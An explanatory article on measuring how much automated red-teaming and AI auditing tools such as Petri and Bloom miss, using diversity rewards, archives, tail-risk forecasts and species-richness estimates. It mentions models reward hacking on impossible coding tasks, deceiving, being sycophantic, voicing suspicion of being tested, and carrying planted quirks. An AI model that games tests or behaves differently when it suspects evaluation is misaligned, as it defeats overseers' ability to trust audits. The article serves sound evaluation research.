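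Their remedy adds an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards to the objective. One reward is higher when a test shares fewer word sequences with all earlier tests, and the other when its embedding is less similar to those of earlier tests. Both rewards therefore fall each time the tester repeats a test. In the first experiment, the tester added a few words to the start of a film review, GPT-2 continued the text, and a classifier checked the continuation for toxic language. The new method caused about as many failures as ordinary reinforcement learning, but its tests were much more varied. On instruction-following tasks, it produced both more failures and more varied tests.

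Hong and colleagues also tried an existing method that rewards variety in the tested system's *responses*. It didn't make the tests varied, since a tester can earn that reward by reusing the same tests.

Some of these gains are to be expected, because the researchers measured diversity by word overlap and embedding distance, the same two properties they rewarded. The method also needs a classifier that recognizes the failure, so it can find unexpected ways to cause toxic language but not kinds of failure that the classifier doesn't score.

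### Archives of situations

Another approach is to keep an archive of tests organized by type of situation. A team testing a customer-service assistant might sort tests by ten tasks, five types of customer and four languages, which gives 200 cells. The search keeps the most revealing test in each cell, so a new test competes only with others of its type. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that without the cells, a search guided by a single score can keep selecting one effective family of tests.

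A related method, novelty search, selects only for behavior unlike anything seen before, regardless of score. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as well suited to testing, because a run often only passes or fails, which gives the search no gradual score to improve.

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) counts a cell in the archive as covered once the search has scored one valid test in it, whether or not that test exposed a problem. Higher coverage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the search has found worse failures. People also define the cells, so if nobody thought to include customers who share an account, the archive can reach 100% coverage without a single test of that situation.

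Some newer tools search without a fixed grid. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces SURF, which starts from a written description of a failure, such as correcting a user who was right. It then tries combinations of prompt attributes and concentrates on those that produce the failure. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a tree search to group individual errors into recurring types, and reports a much broader range of failures than fixed benchmarks revealed. Concentrating on areas where failures have been found yields more examples per test but leaves fewer tests for areas where none have.

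### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. An auditor model reads a short "seed" describing a scenario, then plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model calls. A judge model scores the conversation for behaviors such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seeds to 181. Two auditors each ran every seed and three judges scored each conversation, which produced 362 conversations and 1,086 scores for each tested model. The number of seeds indicates coverage better than the number of scores, because having three judges score the same conversation adds no new situations.

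Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out each behavior, which is "largely arbitrary". A score can also be low because the model didn't notice the opportunity to misbehave. When the developers made the scenarios more realistic, Claude models voiced suspicion of being tested about half as often, but some models overlooked the planted opportunity because it now came later, among mundane details. Someone has to read the conversation to tell such a run from good behavior.

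*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that measures one chosen behavior in depth. The tool works out what the behavior involves, generates scenarios, runs them and judges the results. A diversity setting controls how many of the scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each. Reporting "50 tests" without stating this setting would overstate the coverage fivefold.

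Petri 3.0 connects the two tools. Its add-on, Dish, can test a model with its real system prompt and the real software around it. According to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026), Petri 3.0 was released in May 2026, when the nonprofit Meridian Labs took over Petri's development.

An October 2026 experiment shows how much the results depend on what the auditor knows. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, here meaning unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. They tested four pairs of auditor and target, usually with 20 runs per condition, and scored the behavior from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor records of the target's earlier benchmark runs raised the average score in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But giving the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark's paper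 produced most of the same increase.

The abstract probably helped by telling the auditor what kind of situation to create. Nobody can write such a description for an unanticipated failure, so a low score from an uninformed auditor is weak evidence that the failure is rare. The increase didn't recur when the researchers framed the same behavior differently, and there was no consistent effect for sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions.

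Giving the auditor a real software project for inspiration had the opposite effect on reward hacking. In the two pairs where scores started high enough to fall, they dropped from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Slater and colleagues had suggested beforehand that a fixed project might lock the auditor into one setting and limit its creative choices. The drop is consistent with that explanation, but they didn't measure how varied the scenarios were.

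### Forecasting from near misses

Even in the right situation, a system may fail only once in thousands of answers. Jones and colleagues use near misses to estimate such risks. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that an answer shows the unwanted behavior. This can be above zero even if every answer so far has been fine. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

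The forecast extrapolates from the highest probabilities. If the worst query's probability of producing the behavior is written as 10⁻ᵈ, then in the researchers' model each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies d by the same factor. For example, if d is 4 for the worst of 100 queries and 3 for the worst of 1,000, the factor is ¾, so d should be about 2.25 for 10,000 queries and 1.69 for 100,000. The worst query's probability would therefore rise from 0.01% among 100 queries to about 2% among 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the small set.

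When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for harmful requests were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all set sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. On the multiple-choice questions, the average error was 0.05, but it was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the small set had made the bad answer more likely than the good one.

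*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to estimate the chance that at least one of a given number of future queries will exceed a chosen level of risk.

Both methods require someone to name the behavior first. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. This was true by design in their experiments, because one model wrote both sets from the same instructions. The accuracy they report is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in situations that the model never writes.

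### How many kinds of failure remain?

A team can also use the failures its tests found to estimate how much the tests missed. It first has to sort the failing runs into kinds, for example by treating two failures as the same kind if fixing one would probably fix the other. A set of 400 failing runs might contain 60 kinds, of which 20 appeared once and 10 appeared twice.

The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next failing run will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen only once by the number of runs, which here gives 20/400, or 5%. This works because, if we set aside one of the 400 runs at random, its kind is missing from the other 399 only if that kind appeared only once, which is true of 20 runs. The counts are small, so the true value could easily be 2% or 8%.

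Chao's estimate gives a minimum for the total number of kinds:

total ≥ kinds seen + (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)

In the example, the estimate is 60 + 400/20 = 80 kinds, so at least 20 probably remain unseen. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that common kinds contain almost no information about what a sample has missed, so the formula uses only the rarest kinds to estimate the number unseen.

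The formula follows from assuming that every kind turns up equally often, λ times on average. By the Poisson distribution, the numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice therefore gives the number never seen. Real kinds differ in frequency, so the true number of unseen kinds is higher than the formula gives. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, found that simple estimates of this type tend to be too low when frequencies vary widely and the sample is small.

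The number of unseen kinds of failure and their share of all failures measure different things. If 20 unseen kinds make up 5% of failures, each accounts for about 0.25% on average, but a rare kind may still be the most harmful. Another formula in the review predicts how many new kinds further testing will find, which is about eight for 200 more failing runs. The review warns against using it to predict results for more additional runs than have already been collected.

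Sorting errors can change both estimates considerably. If five of the 20 kinds seen once were really mislabeled examples of common kinds, those five wrong labels out of 400 would lower the Good-Turing estimate to 3.75% and Chao's by 14 kinds, to about 66. Someone should recheck every kind that appears only once or twice.

### The estimates at work in software testing

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these estimates from ecology to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which a program feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to other software. In his main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested an image-processing library for a week. The "kinds" were the different paths an input could take through the code.

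After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice. The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million, and AFL had found an estimated 78% of the paths it could reach. After 24 hours, these estimates were below one in a million and about 98%. AFL's ordinary display gave conflicting evidence. The number of paths had grown by only about 150 between the two checks, which suggested that few were left to find. But the last new path had appeared 18 minutes before the first check and only 31 seconds before the second, which suggested that many remained.

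The estimated totals were less steady than those percentages suggest. The percentages imply a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. One reason is that the formulas assume independent random draws, while AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that worked. The same problem affects any model-written tests that adapt to previous results. The estimates are sounder when they come from a separate batch of tests, drawn in fresh conversations with fixed instructions.

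Böhme also notes that every statistical claim holds only for inputs that AFL can generate. This is the main limit on using the estimates with language models. The table compares the earlier example with a more collapsed tester.

| | Varied tester | Collapsed tester |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs | 400 | 400 |
| Kinds found | 60 | 12 |
| Seen once | 20 | 1 |
| Seen twice | 10 | 2 |
| Chance that the next failure is new | 5% | 0.25% |
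| Estimated minimum number of kinds | 80 | 12 |

The collapsed tester found a fifth as many kinds of failure, but its estimates suggest that testing is almost complete. The estimates are correct in the narrow sense that running the same tester longer would find little more.

*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) recommends the Good-Turing fraction, calculated over all test runs, as a cautious estimate of the risk to the next user. The estimate is cautious only if the tests match what users do. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the reasoning to deployed machine-learning systems, and counts situations with too little data as well as those with none. This is useful because a system that fails one time in ten will usually pass a single test.

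### When the second tester has the same habits

Adding a second model seems an obvious way to check how many kinds of failure the first one missed. Suppose each model finds 60 kinds, and 48 of them are the same. The first model then found 48 of the second model's 60, or 80%. If the models worked independently, the first probably found about 80% of all kinds. That implies a total of about 75, of which the two models together found 72.

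But models often give similar answers to open questions, so the overlap may come from that similarity. If there are 150 kinds of failure, and both models write only situations that can reveal the same 75, the calculation still gives 75. The team would believe it had found 96% of the kinds when it had found 48%.

Gupta and colleagues found this kind of gap when they had four models write questions to test for political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy, so combining their questions would have added some variety. But none of the setups produced many cultural questions, so combining them wouldn't have filled that gap.

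The tester may also share blind spots with the system it tests. If both were trained on similar data, the tester will seldom write tests for situations that were rare in that data, and the tested system will have had little training on them. Tests would then be scarcest where failures are most likely. A judge model trained on similar data may also fail to recognize bad responses in these situations. Prompts that ask for varied lists or name each category can widen the tests, but naming works only for categories someone has already thought of.

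### Checks from outside the model

One check is to plant failures and see how many the tests find. Gupta and colleagues gave a model ten sets of instructions to behave oddly, for example by getting more excitable as a conversation went on. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten altered versions from the ordinary model. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. Bloom had a description of each quirk, so this tested whether it could measure a known behavior. *AuditBench* (2026) comes closer to testing discovery because it hides the models' planted behaviors from the auditing tool.

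Finding 18 of 20 planted failures would be encouraging, but with so few trials the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A larger problem is that somebody had to think of each planted failure. People outside the testing team should choose the failures, preferably from past incidents that surprised the developers, and include some that occur only in unusual situations.

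Human testers and real incidents provide a comparison that doesn't depend on what a model can generate. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system whose 4,286 automated tests all kept passing during most of the incidents studied. Having a person use the product was the best way to detect failures, and the developers made this a weekly half-hour session. The study deliberately collected failures that the tests had missed, so it can't show how often the tests worked.

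Incident reports also give a direct estimate of the tests' coverage. If users report 30 kinds of failure after release and the tests had already found 12 of them, the tests covered 40% of the reported kinds. The incidents should have happened after the tests, so that neither the testers nor the model could have read about them. Several sources of reports are better than one, because users don't notice or report everything, and people who do the same job share habits.

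The most direct remedy is to base tests on real usage. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past queries or a small trial release, and Anthropic recommends drawing on real incidents for Petri's seeds. A team can sample past conversations at random and have the model turn each into a test, changing the details but keeping the situation. A situation that comes up in one conversation in 1,000 will then appear in about one test in 1,000, even if the model would rarely have produced it on its own.

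Past conversations can't include uses people haven't tried yet, and users change what they ask as systems become more capable. A new product has no past conversations. A trial with 500 people has only a 39% chance of including a situation that one user in 1,000 would bring, so the team should keep adding real conversations to the tests after release.
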